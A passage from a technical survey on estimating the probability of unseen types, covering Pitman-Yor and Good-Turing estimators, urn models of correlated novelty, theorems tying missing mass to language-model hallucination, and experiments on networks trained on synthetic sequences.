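Suppose a population has 500 equally common types. A sample of 1,000 observations will contain about 432 of them, so the probability that the next observation is one of the other 68 is 0.136. For uniform data like these, the fitting procedure that Contardi and colleagues used chose d = 0. The best-fitting θ is then about 288, which puts the probability of a new type at 0.224.

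The 95 per cent credible interval, which should contain the true value with that probability if the prior is right, runs from 0.20 to 0.25, well above the true value of 0.136. The fitted model also predicts about 166 new types in the next 1,000 observations, when only 68 unseen types remain. The Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of singletons, is about 0.135. A negative discount, which suits finite populations, would also have worked, but the procedure restricts d to values of zero or above.

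A wrong base distribution can make a forecast inaccurate even when the total probability given to new types is right. Franssen and van der Vaart (2021), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type*, studied credible intervals for the probability of a chosen set of types, such as all water birds.

Suppose that in 1,000 sightings of 300 bird species, half the sightings and half the species are water birds, but the base distribution gives water birds a probability of only 0.1. With d = 0.5 and θ small enough to ignore, the process moves 0.15 of the total probability from seen species to new ones and assigns a tenth of that to water birds. Its forecast for water birds is therefore 0.44. The observed proportion is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.016, so an interval of about 0.03 either side of 0.44 will usually miss the true proportion.

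In general, this bias is dK/n times the gap between the set's share of the base distribution and its share of the seen types. Ordinary sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible only if K grows more slowly than √n. For probabilities that fall as a power of rank, Franssen and van der Vaart show that the power must exceed 2, which corresponds to a true tail exponent below 0.5. The vocabulary of wikitext-2 has a growth exponent of 0.75, well above that limit. Estimating d from the data does not remove the bias, and in their simulations the intervals' coverage of the truth could be arbitrarily low. The bias depends only on the sample and the chosen prior, so they propose calculating it and shifting the interval to compensate.

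Intervals are more robust for the probability of the most common unseen type. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, put an upper limit on this probability. Their method relies on the fact that the largest of several probabilities can't exceed the rth root of the sum of their rth powers, and that the Pitman-Yor process gives the average of this sum exactly. They prove that under mild assumptions the limit holds at least as often as stated in large samples, even if no Pitman-Yor process generated the data.

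For the earlier example of 1,000 observations and 300 types, with d = 0.5 and θ = 10, the same steps give a 95 per cent limit of about 0.0065. New types have a total probability of 0.158 in this example, so at least a couple of dozen types must share it. Colombi and colleagues apply the method to police records of the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia-type organisation, around Milan. A low limit would suggest that any local branches the investigators missed were small.

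### When one novelty leads to another

Someone who discovers a band often plays several more of its songs the same week. Counts of songs don't record this, because they are the same whatever order the songs were played in.

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, modelled such chains of discovery with an urn. They took the idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists, which expands whenever one of them comes into being. The urn starts with N₀ balls of different colours. After each draw:

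- the ball goes back with ρ extra copies of itself;
- if its colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls of brand-new colours go in as well.

After t draws that have produced D colours, the probability of another new colour is

(N₀ + νD)/(N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the number of undrawn colours rises by ν. If ν is less than ρ, the copies come to dominate the urn and D rises by about νD/(ρt) per draw, so D grows as t^(ν/ρ). If ν equals ρ, D grows as t/log t.

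If ν exceeds ρ, D grows in proportion to t, and the probability of a new colour settles at (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), which is about 0.45 when ν = 10 and ρ = 5. No Pitman-Yor process can match this, because its new-type probability always falls towards zero. In Hoppe's urn, which gives the Dirichlet process, D grows only logarithmically. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that this is because drawing a new colour there doesn't make further new colours more likely.

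A model with triggering can still be exchangeable. *Taylor's law in innovation processes* (Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues, 2020) considers a version in which a new colour gets only ρ − (ν + 1) extra copies, so that every draw adds exactly ρ balls. The probability of a new colour becomes (N₀ + νD)/(N₀ + ρt). Dividing top and bottom by ρ gives the Pitman-Yor rule, which is exchangeable, with d = ν/ρ and θ = N₀/ρ.

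The original urn is not exchangeable, because a novelty adds more balls than a repeat does. With N₀ = 1, ρ = 2 and ν = 1, the sequence "new, repeat, new" has probability 3/5 × 2/7 = 6/35, while "new, new, repeat of the second" has probability 2/5 × 3/9 = 2/15. Exchangeability would make these equal, since each sequence contains one colour twice and another once. In the balanced version, both have probability 2/15. Vocabulary grows with the same exponent, ν/ρ, in both urns, so a good fit to vocabulary growth is no evidence that the data are exchangeable.

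Shuffling the data is a better test. Tria, Loreto and colleagues studied edits to Wikipedia pages and songs played on the music site Last.fm, grouping pages by the page that first linked to them and songs by artist. Items from the same group came closer together in time than in shuffled copies of the data. The basic urn does not produce this clustering, so they added a rule that makes colours unrelated to the last draw less likely to come next. An exchangeable forecast can't anticipate the clustering, because shuffling the data would not change the forecast.

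In *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties*, Santoro, Petri and Tria (2025) fitted the balanced urn, a Pitman-Yor process, to the growth in the number of types, then compared its predictions with the observed gaps between successive novelties. The gaps matched for GitHub and Twitter, but in Wikipedia and a large collection of English books, very long gaps were much more common than the model predicted.

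The model did fit single Wikipedia pages, which suggested that the long gaps came from joining separate texts. Santoro and colleagues tested this by fitting an urn model to each text, generating an artificial text from each model and joining these texts. The joined sequences reproduced the long gaps in both collections, but not the pattern of short gaps in the books. A forecaster who treats a library as one exchangeable sequence can therefore get the average rate of new words right and still misjudge when new words will appear.

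### New combinations of familiar items

Forecasts of new types are also of little use for predicting new combinations. In *The dynamics of higher-order novelties*, Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2023) counted the first appearances of single items, consecutive pairs (such as "ring to" in "One ring to rule them all") and triples. They fitted a separate growth exponent to the number of distinct pairs. Last.fm listeners who discovered songs at the same rate could differ widely in how quickly they produced new pairs of songs.

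The urn with triggering cannot reproduce this difference. In its simulated sequences, the exponent for pairs is only slightly above the exponent for single items, and Di Bona and colleagues calculate that the gap vanishes as the sequence gets longer. In the exchangeable version, this happens because successive items are independent draws from one distribution, so the frequencies of single items determine the frequencies of pairs.

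Di Bona and colleagues replaced the urn with a walk on a growing network, where nodes are items and each step follows a link between two of them. Visiting a node for the first time adds new nodes, and using a link for the first time adds new links between familiar nodes, so new items and new pairs can appear at different rates. With one choice of parameters, the exponent was 0.56 for items and 0.87 for pairs. Fitting the walk to most books required more new links than new nodes, as one would expect if writers mostly recombine words they have already used.

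Patents are a more extreme case. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) describes an analysis of 200 years of US patent records in which new technology classes appeared ever more slowly, while patents combining two classes for the first time appeared at a steady rate. A forecast based on single classes would have implied that novel inventions were running out.

### Counts from one place and novelty in another

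Suppose a wood has 20 common bird species, which make up 99 per cent of sightings, and 100 rare ones that share the other 1 per cent equally. A log of 1,000 sightings will miss about 90 of the rare species and contain about nine singletons. The Good-Turing estimate and the true missing mass are both about 0.009.

The same 120 species live at a nearby marsh, but there the rare ones make up 80 per cent of sightings, again in equal shares. The probability that the first bird seen at the marsh is new to the log is about 0.72, compared with 0.009 for the next bird in the wood. The log is the same wherever its owner goes next, so any calculation from its counts alone gives the same forecast for both places. This applies to both the Pitman-Yor and Good-Turing forecasts, and a larger sample from the wood would only make the forecast for the wood more precise.

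A limit on how much the two places differ would help. If no species is more than w times as common at the marsh as in the wood, the probability that a bird seen at the marsh belongs to a species not in the log is at most w times the missing mass in the wood. Here w is 80, so the upper bound is 80 × 0.009 = 0.72. But the log contains no information about w, and no finite w exists if the marsh has even one species that never visits the wood.

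A few sightings in the marsh are more useful for forecasting new species there than many sightings in the wood. If 36 of the first 50 marsh sightings are of species absent from the log, the estimated probability of such a sighting is 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.06.

A forecaster's own actions can also change the population. *NOVA* analyses AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check, and retrain on them. A Good-Turing estimate from one batch describes the generator that produced it, but retraining gives the next generator a different distribution. In the paper's model, retraining that keeps rewarding early successes can mean the system never makes some valid discoveries that the first generator could have made. Mixing the original distribution back in at each round prevents this.

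### Predicting a type nobody has thought of

Colombi and colleagues use a model in which labels are only identifiers drawn from a continuous distribution, so every particular label has probability zero in advance. Such labels are enough for counting species, but a model can predict owls only if its base distribution includes them, however much probability it assigns to new species.

Better estimators still need someone to supply a list of the possible items. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, estimate the probability of each item on such a list from its count. They compare estimators with an ideal one that is given all the probabilities but not which item has which. As the sample size n grows, their estimator's worst-case excess error over this ideal shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), the best possible rate, while a standard modified Good–Turing method does no better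 than about n^(−1/2). But their estimator still gives every item with a count of zero the same probability.

A version of this problem arises when scientists test theories. Bayes' theorem needs a set of hypotheses that covers every possibility, so a careful scientist adds one that amounts to "none of the above". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis, and it is difficult to use because it makes no definite predictions.

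Suppose theory A has a prior probability of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.01, while theory B has 0.3 and 0.002. The catch-all has the remaining 0.1. After the evidence, the catch-all's probability could be anything from 0 to 0.94, depending on how probable it makes the evidence. Theory A ends up ten times as probable as theory B in every case, so the evidence can rank the known theories without showing whether either is likely to be true.

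Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the catch-all deserves a lot of probability. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked how beliefs should change when somebody thinks of a new possibility. Under their "reverse Bayesianism", the old possibilities lose probability in proportion to what they had, so the ratios between them stay the same. The Pitman-Yor process does the same when a new type appears. In the walker's log, the robin is 3.6/1.6 = 2.25 times as probable as the wren both before and after the first nuthatch.

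Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2021 that becoming aware of a possibility can be a good reason to change those ratios. For instance, if the new species is a hawk that hunts wrens, the walker has reason to expect fewer wrens relative to robins.

A forecaster can still estimate how often surprises occur. Good estimated the chance of a new moth species at one in 450 without describing any such species. Sandy Zabell gave the philosophical justification in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), which assigns probabilities to patterns of sameness, such as "the third observation matches the first but not the second". These patterns don't name the types, so a forecaster can state them before knowing what the types are.

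Stanford's argument is also an estimate of this kind, since it infers the chance that an unconceived theory exists today from how often such theories existed in the past. Its data are much less suitable than Good's. The light trap caught thousands of moths, which were sorted into species by a fixed rule. Any field has only a few major theories, historians disagree about which ones count as new, and each theory responds to earlier ones.

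## Theorems about calibrated models and statements never seen in training

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used the missing mass to prove a lower limit on how often certain models do this.

### From missing mass to false statements

The types here are statements, such as a claim about what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and two wordings of the same statement count as one type. Kalai and Vempala assume a large but finite set of plausible statements. A fact is any statement with a positive probability of appearing in a document, and the other plausible statements are hallucinations. The training data are n independent documents, each containing at most one statement, and no statement in them is false. The model then generates statements without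 a prompt.

Their definition of calibration applies to whole statements instead of tokens. A model is calibrated if, for every probability it assigns, the statements given that probability have the same average probability in real documents. For example, if a model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.0001, it is calibrated on that group as long as the group makes up 10 per cent of what real documents state. Twenty of the statements could account for all of that 10 per cent while the other 980 are false.

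Replacing every statement's true probability with its group's average gives a calibrated distribution. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match it. With at least 99 per cent probability, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

false-statement rate ≥ singletons/n − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/false statements) − 7/√n

Suppose a model learns from a million statements about people's lunches, a fifth of which appear only once, and there are a million possible false statements for every fact. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must generate false statements at least 19.3 per cent of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.1, this minimum drops to 9.3 per cent. With a miscalibration above 0.193, the bound is negative and gives no information about the rate.

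The proof first shows that a calibrated model gives unseen statements at least nearly as much total probability as they really have. It then shows that almost none of this probability can fall on unseen facts, because, by assumption, the training data do not indicate which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are a million times as numerous.

Calibration in this sense sets a minimum for the probability of unseen statements but no maximum. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is calibrated, but nearly everything it generates is false.

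Kalai and Vempala use a deliberately crude model to show that no general bound can be much higher than this one. The model divides the Good-Turing estimate equally among all unseen statements and the remaining probability equally among the seen ones. It is almost calibrated, and its false-statement rate never exceeds the Good-Turing estimate. A Pitman-Yor process with a uniform base distribution over all possible statements would behave similarly. It would give new statements a sensible amount of probability in total, but nearly all of it would go to false ones.

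The limit applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches are singletons, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false. The titles of published papers usually appear in many places, so a model has no statistical reason to invent references. Language models became notorious for inventing them anyway, so singletons explain only some hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala think the invented references may reflect limited capacity to store so many facts.

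### Innovation

The bound leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026) answer this question in *Innovation* using a model's *innovation rate*, the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. The innovation rate is the model's new-type probability when the types are statements.

A model that hallucinates must give probability to unseen statements, because the training data contain no falsehoods. The converse relies on Kalai and Vempala's assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. If there are at most K facts and U unseen statements, each unseen statement is a fact with probability at most K/U. A model that gives probability to any unseen statement will therefore hallucinate with probability at least 1 − K/U, whether or not it is calibrated. Within this framework, only a model that repeats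 its training data is certain not to hallucinate.

Das and Srivastava also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false share of a model's innovation is at least 1 − K/(δU). If there are a million unseen statements for every fact and δ is 0.01, then with probability at least 0.99, at least 99.99 per cent of the innovation is false. A model with an innovation rate of 0.05 would then produce false statements almost 5 per cent of the time.

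Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training data. Kalai and Vempala's does, unless one also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected probability of appearing. Without that assumption, the error term in the lunch example exceeds 0.20 after only about 2,000 statements. Das and Srivastava's result shows that more data cannot eliminate false statements from a model that continues to innovate, although Kalai and Vempala's bound might suggest otherwise. More data may lead a model to innovate less, but the false share of its remaining innovations stays just as high.

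The result is much weaker when stated in terms of missing mass. Without the extra assumption, it guarantees only that a calibrated model's false-statement rate is at least roughly the missing mass divided by K + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, that is two in ten million.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. When they trained these models on invented biographies, the innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal. They also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share judged not to be plausible reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. But n-gram models often produce gibberish when they depart from their training data, so this result is weak evidence about models that have learnt to write sensible new sentences.

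### Facts and rules

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out generalisation. It is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic. A model that has learnt how to compare numbers can recognise that 17 < 252,395 without having seen that statement. Kalai and Vempala exclude such "systematic" facts from their theorem and say there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) similarly separates transferable rules from atomic facts.

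Many facts fall between these extremes. Someone who usually eats at the same café is more likely to have eaten there last Tuesday than anywhere else. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a number r. An unseen statement's chance of being true can be at most r times the average, and so can its expected probability of appearing. The 0.0003 term in the lunch example is then multiplied by r, so the limit falls to zero when r is about 640. Yet a statement 640 times as likely as average to be true would still be true less than once in a thousand cases.

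Das and Srivastava's bound remains informative when there is more structure. At r = 640, it still implies that about 94 per cent of innovation is false. It becomes uninformative when r reaches 10,000, where the most likely unseen statements could have a 1 per cent chance of being true. Both theorems therefore provide little information about subjects where the training data give good clues to what is missing.

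### Allowing a model to say "I don't know"

The first theorem handles birthdays badly, even though they are arbitrary facts. Each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods is 300/364, or 0.82, which cancels any realistic singleton rate. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues solves this problem and also accounts for prompts and the answer "I don't know".

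In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list. The N training examples either give that answer or abstain, and a singleton is a question answered exactly once. With at least 99 per cent probability:

error rate ≥ singletons/N − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is a weaker measure, taken at only one probability threshold. If a fifth of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18 per cent of the time. With a million examples and the same share of singletons, the minimum is about 8 per cent.

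The proof turns the language model into a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate is at least twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true and false answers. No classifier can identify the correct birthday of someone absent from the data, so a calibrated model must generate many wrong dates.

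A model makes no errors if it always answers "I don't know", or if it looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, whose training in next-word prediction favours calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the answers above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. Models that never hallucinate must be miscalibrated, and later training can cause miscalibration. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

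Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the hallucinations that remain after later training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for errors. At t = 0.75, an error loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent.

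A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. Four leading models from 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The questions in the results below did not mention how answers would be scored:

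| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 | Same score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. The researchers also ran a version that stated the scoring rule in each question. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks have contributed to hallucination in practice.

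Abstaining moves probability from particular unseen answers to "I don't know". This prevents errors, but it doesn't help the model identify the right answer.

### Experiments with singleton facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether false statements become more common as the share of singletons rises. They used film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the share of singletons, while keeping the samples independent, by repeating facts different numbers of times and sampling 10,000 with replacement.

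Miao and Kearns then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and generated 10,000 new entries from each. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 per cent. The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the singleton share because miscalibration also rose. The exact relationship varied with the model and data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects.

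They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving some training examples extra weight. In one set of bigram experiments, counting 312 of the 5,000 examples one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example one extra time had no effect because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

The same idea worked less consistently in neural networks. Miao and Kearns trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, which are older and fairly small language models, on invented biographies with seven attributes. In the smaller T5, with 27.65 per cent singletons, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40 per cent. But its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the repetition began, whereas it kept improving under ordinary training.

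For GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models. The theorem applies to any learning algorithm but gives only a lower bound, so it can't predict whether a particular kind of miscalibration will help.

Miao and Kearns think the repetition works by making models overconfident about certain training facts, so that they generate fewer uncertain statements. If so, repetition reduces the total probability on unseen statements without improving how that probability is distributed among them. They warn that a model may also repeat these facts too often, and that duplication could harm its ability to learn general rules.

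### Unseen statements that are true

Scientific discoveries are also absent from the training data, so reducing all innovation would also reduce discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for true unseen statements. They add a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out, each with a probability of being true between α and β. All other unseen statements remain indistinguishable from one another.

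If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, a model's frontier statements are expected to include between one discovery for every nine falsehoods and three for every seven. If the singleton rate is 0.20, the model is perfectly calibrated, and half its probability on unseen statements is on the frontier, then the total probability of discoveries is between 0.01 and 0.06, ignoring sampling error. The singleton rate alone can't narrow this range, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate.

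They tested the theory by training two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a copy from September 2025. A singleton was a combination of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example. Both models recovered more of the new formulas as the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent. In a further test of gpt-oss-20b on held-out formulas from the older copy, false outputs rose along with discoveries.

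Uzunoglu and colleagues then held the number of element combinations at 5,000 in a training set of 10,000 examples, and discoveries still increased with the number of singletons. But adding singletons also made the remaining combinations more frequent on average. With no singletons, every combination appeared twice, whereas at the highest share 4,000 appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. The researchers also chose the singleton shares, so the shares were not estimates of missing mass from an independent sample. The results support a link between rare examples and discovery, but they don't directly test the Good-Turing part of the theory.

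A reliable check on the outputs could separate discoveries from falsehoods, but *NOVA* shows that the check must become stricter as discoveries get rarer. Suppose a model gives unseen statements a total probability of 0.20, including 0.002 for true ones, and the check accepts every true statement and 1 per cent of false ones. About half of the accepted new statements will be false. If the easy discoveries run out and the probability of true unseen statements drops to 0.0002, the same check will accept about ten false statements for every true one. The total for unseen statements is 0.20 in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of it would not reveal the change.

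## Experiments with synthetic sequences where the correct forecast is known

Theorems about arbitrary facts don't show how well a network forecasts novelty when the data contain patterns it could learn. Researchers can measure this by generating each training sequence from a new source, drawn from a prior they have chosen. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible forecast at every step, meaning that no other predictor with the same information has a lower average loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, in nats for natural logarithms or bits for base 2. The network is trained to reduce this same loss, and the gap between its loss and the Bayesian loss shows how closely it has learnt to forecast from the prior.

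### Recognising the first member of a new class

Snell, Bencomo and Griffiths (2024), in *A Metalearned Neural Circuit for Nonparametric Bayesian Inference*, trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. They drew the sequences from a Chinese restaurant process with θ = 1 and no discount, which is a Dirichlet process. Each table was a cluster of points on a plane, with its own centre and spread. At each step the network received a point, gave a probability to each possible label, and then received the true label. A sequence of 100 points contained about five clusters on average.

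The network has 100 outputs, one for each label that could appear in a sequence of this length. A mask removes every label except those already used and the next one. If three classes have appeared, only labels 1 to 4 remain, and the probability of label 4 is the probability that the current point belongs to a new class. The network can therefore add classes as it goes, up to 100.

Snell and colleagues compared the network with a particle filter, a method that keeps many weighted guesses about the labels so far. When the filter receives the true label after every prediction, no past labels need guessing, and its calculation on the synthetic points is exact Bayesian inference. Its loss of 0.048 nats per step is therefore the lowest achievable on average, and the network came close with 0.076. A predictor that used only the class counts had a loss of about 1 nat.

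| Average loss per step, in nats | Class counts only | Particle filter | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 1.006 | 0.048 | 0.076 |
| ImageNet, classes used in training | 1.005 | 0.848 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet, other classes | 1.003 | 0.933 | 0.680 |

The network overtook the filter when the true labels were withheld and each method had to group the points itself. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true clusters and 0 is chance, the network scored 0.92 and the filter 0.77. The filter now had to rely on 100 guesses at the full labelling, and Snell and colleagues suspect that these covered too few of the possibilities. The network was also about ten times as fast.

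These scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how well the network predicts the amount of novelty. The network sees each point before labelling it, and a point far from every known cluster is easy to recognise as new. Forecasting that a new class is about to appear is a different task. Snell and colleagues also don't score the new-class probability separately, and an average over all steps can hide a large error in it. A forecaster that used only the counts and halved every new-class probability would lose 0.009 nats per step, a third of the gap between the network and exact Bayes.

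For the ImageNet tests, a pretrained image model turned each photograph into 512 numbers. Snell and colleagues used 500 classes for training and held out 500 for testing. The particle filter did badly because it needs a formula for how images vary within a class, and the one they devised fitted poorly. On the held-out classes, the network's loss rose from 0.255 to 0.680. New classes arrived at the same rate as before, but it had become harder to judge which images belonged together.

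They then applied networks trained on ImageNet to iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things labelled at seven levels from kingdom to species. They compared the results with those of a Dirichlet process that used only the counts, with θ tuned for each level. The network had a lower loss for kingdoms (0.42 against 0.70), phyla and classes, but a higher loss for the four finer levels, including species (0.39 against 0.28). The best θ for species was about 1,585, which gives a probability of 0.94 that the hundredth photograph shows a new species. The available network with the closest θ had been trained at 200, which gives a probability of 0.67, so at least part of its higher loss probably came from assigning too little probability to new species. Large values of θ are hard to train on because classes rarely repeat.

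A further test varied θ between training and testing, with sequences of 500 images from held-out ImageNet classes. On test sequences with θ = 1, the network trained at θ = 1 had a loss of 0.76 nats per step, and the one trained at θ = 200 had a loss of 2.30. On test sequences with θ = 200, their losses were 4.94 and 3.08 respectively. The networks had learnt from their training sequences how much novelty to expect, and seeing hundreds of images from a more or less varied source did not fully correct that expectation.

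A Dirichlet process with a fixed θ behaves the same way, since its probability of producing a new type does not depend on the number of types seen. If θ had varied between training sequences, that number would have carried information about θ, and the best forecast of a new type would have risen with the number of types seen. Snell and colleagues fixed θ for each network, so learning this relationship would not have improved any network's forecasts in training.

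### How attention leaves probability for unseen continuations

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. Its main operation is attention, which predicts from a weighted average of information at earlier positions. Some attention circuits, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current context and copy what came next. A circuit that used only exact matches would give zero probability to any continuation that had not already followed that context.

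D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed how the same circuit can avoid this. They studied sequences in which the next symbol depends on the previous k symbols, and built a two-layer transformer that works as follows:

1. In the first layer, k attention heads copy earlier symbols forward, so that each position holds its own symbol and the k symbols before it.
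2. In the second layer, one head compares the latest k symbols with the k symbols that came before each earlier symbol. Every place where the two agree adds an amount β to that earlier symbol's score.
3. The head gives each earlier symbol a weight of e raised to the power of its score. A special token at the start of the sequence has a fixed weight, e^κ, which it divides equally among all V symbols in the vocabulary.
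4. The probability of a symbol is its share of the total weight.

In a formula, the probability that symbol m comes next is

(e^κ/V + total weight of earlier occurrences of m) / (e^κ + total weight of all earlier symbols)

Take the sequence A B C D B D A C E A B, with k = 2 and no start token. The current context is "A B", which has occurred once before, followed by C. If β = ln 3, each agreement multiplies the weight by three:

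| Agreement with "A B" | Weight of each | Symbols that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Both symbols | 9 | C |
| Only the B | 3 | D |
| Only the A | 3 | E |
| Neither | 1 | D, B, A, C, A, B |

The total weight is 21. C has probability 10/21, or 0.48, D has 0.19, E has 0.14, and A and B have 0.10 each. The four continuations never seen after "A B" share 0.52. Of these, D and E get the most because each has followed a context that partly matches "A B". D gets more than E because it also appears once after a context that doesn't match at all. This resembles the back-off to shorter contexts in older language models. It happens automatically here because exact matches dominate the total weight once there are enough of them.

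Partial matches provide nothing for a symbol that is absent from the whole sequence. If the vocabulary also contained F, its probability would be exactly zero. The start token fixes this by acting as a pseudo-count, a number added to every real count. When β is very large, only exact matches matter, and a suitable κ gives

(times m has followed this context + α) / (times the context has occurred + αV)

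With α = 1 and the original five symbols, C now has probability 2/6 and the others 1/6 each. The start token divides the probability it reserves for unseen continuations equally among them, whereas partial matches give some more probability than others.

The formula is Johnson's rule for a known list of types. After n occurrences of the context, the start token's share of the total weight is αV/(αV + n), as in the Dirichlet rule with θ = αV. This share doesn't rise with the number of different continuations seen, and the part of it that goes to unseen ones falls as more appear. Suppose two contexts have each occurred four times, one followed by the same symbol every time and the other by four different symbols. With α = 1 and five symbols, the formula gives unseen symbols a total probability of 4/9 (0.44) in the first context and 1/9 (0.11) in the second. A Pitman-Yor process with d = 0.5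 and θ = 0 would give them 0.125 in the first and 0.50 in the second.

The fall is correct for a closed list of five symbols but would be a poor rule for words. Partial matches don't supply the missing dependence either, because their weight depends on how many similar contexts occurred and not on the variety of symbols that followed the exact context. A transformer might still be able to learn a Pitman-Yor rule, since ordinary transformers also have feed-forward layers, which could in principle compute one from the counts.

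D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences drawn from five symbols, with k = 2. In one set of experiments, each context's probabilities were drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, so the exact Bayesian forecast adds a pseudo-count to the observed counts. Models with a start token came close to this forecast at every length tested. Models without one spread their attention over partial matches and also came fairly close. These partly matching contexts carry no real information about the current one, but averaging over enough of them gives a nearly uniform distribution, which works much like a pseudo-count.

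In the other set, contexts that shared their latest symbol had similar probabilities. The trained models had lower losses than every fixed pseudo-count the researchers tried. A version of the construction with two adjustable numbers, one β for each place in the context, did as well as the fully trained models. Training made the β for the latest symbol larger, as expected from how the data were generated. The Bayesian forecast has no simple formula in this case, so the comparison shows that the trained models did better than simpler rules, but not how much they could still improve.

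### What follows a token seen for the first time

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) calculated the exact Bayesian forecast for larger sources, with up to 64 tokens and structure shared across contexts. They trained transformers of two to eight layers and tested them on sequences of about a thousand tokens.

In one family of sources, the next token depends only on the current one. Each token has its own row of probabilities for what follows it, and all 64 rows are distorted copies of one common distribution. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence so far contains no direct evidence about its row. But the transitions from other tokens give evidence about the common distribution, so a good predictor can still do better than guessing.

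The two eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of exact Bayes in all twelve conditions, which combined four degrees of distortion with three sequence lengths. With mild distortion and 64 tokens observed, one of them beat a uniform guess by 0.793 bits, while exact Bayes beat it by 0.799. When the rows were heavily distorted, forecasting from the overall token frequencies lost 0.211 bits more than exact Bayes after 64 tokens, while the transformer lost 0.012 bits more. Some conditions had fewer than 60 suitable sequences, so the smallest differences are within the sampling error.

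A control experiment used sources whose rows had nothing in common except their degree of distortion. For these sources, the correct forecast after a token appears for the first time is uniform. A transformer trained on them lost at most about 0.0005 bits by departing from that forecast, while relying on token frequencies lost between 0.07 and 0.41 bits. The networks therefore used information from other contexts only when the training data had made this useful.

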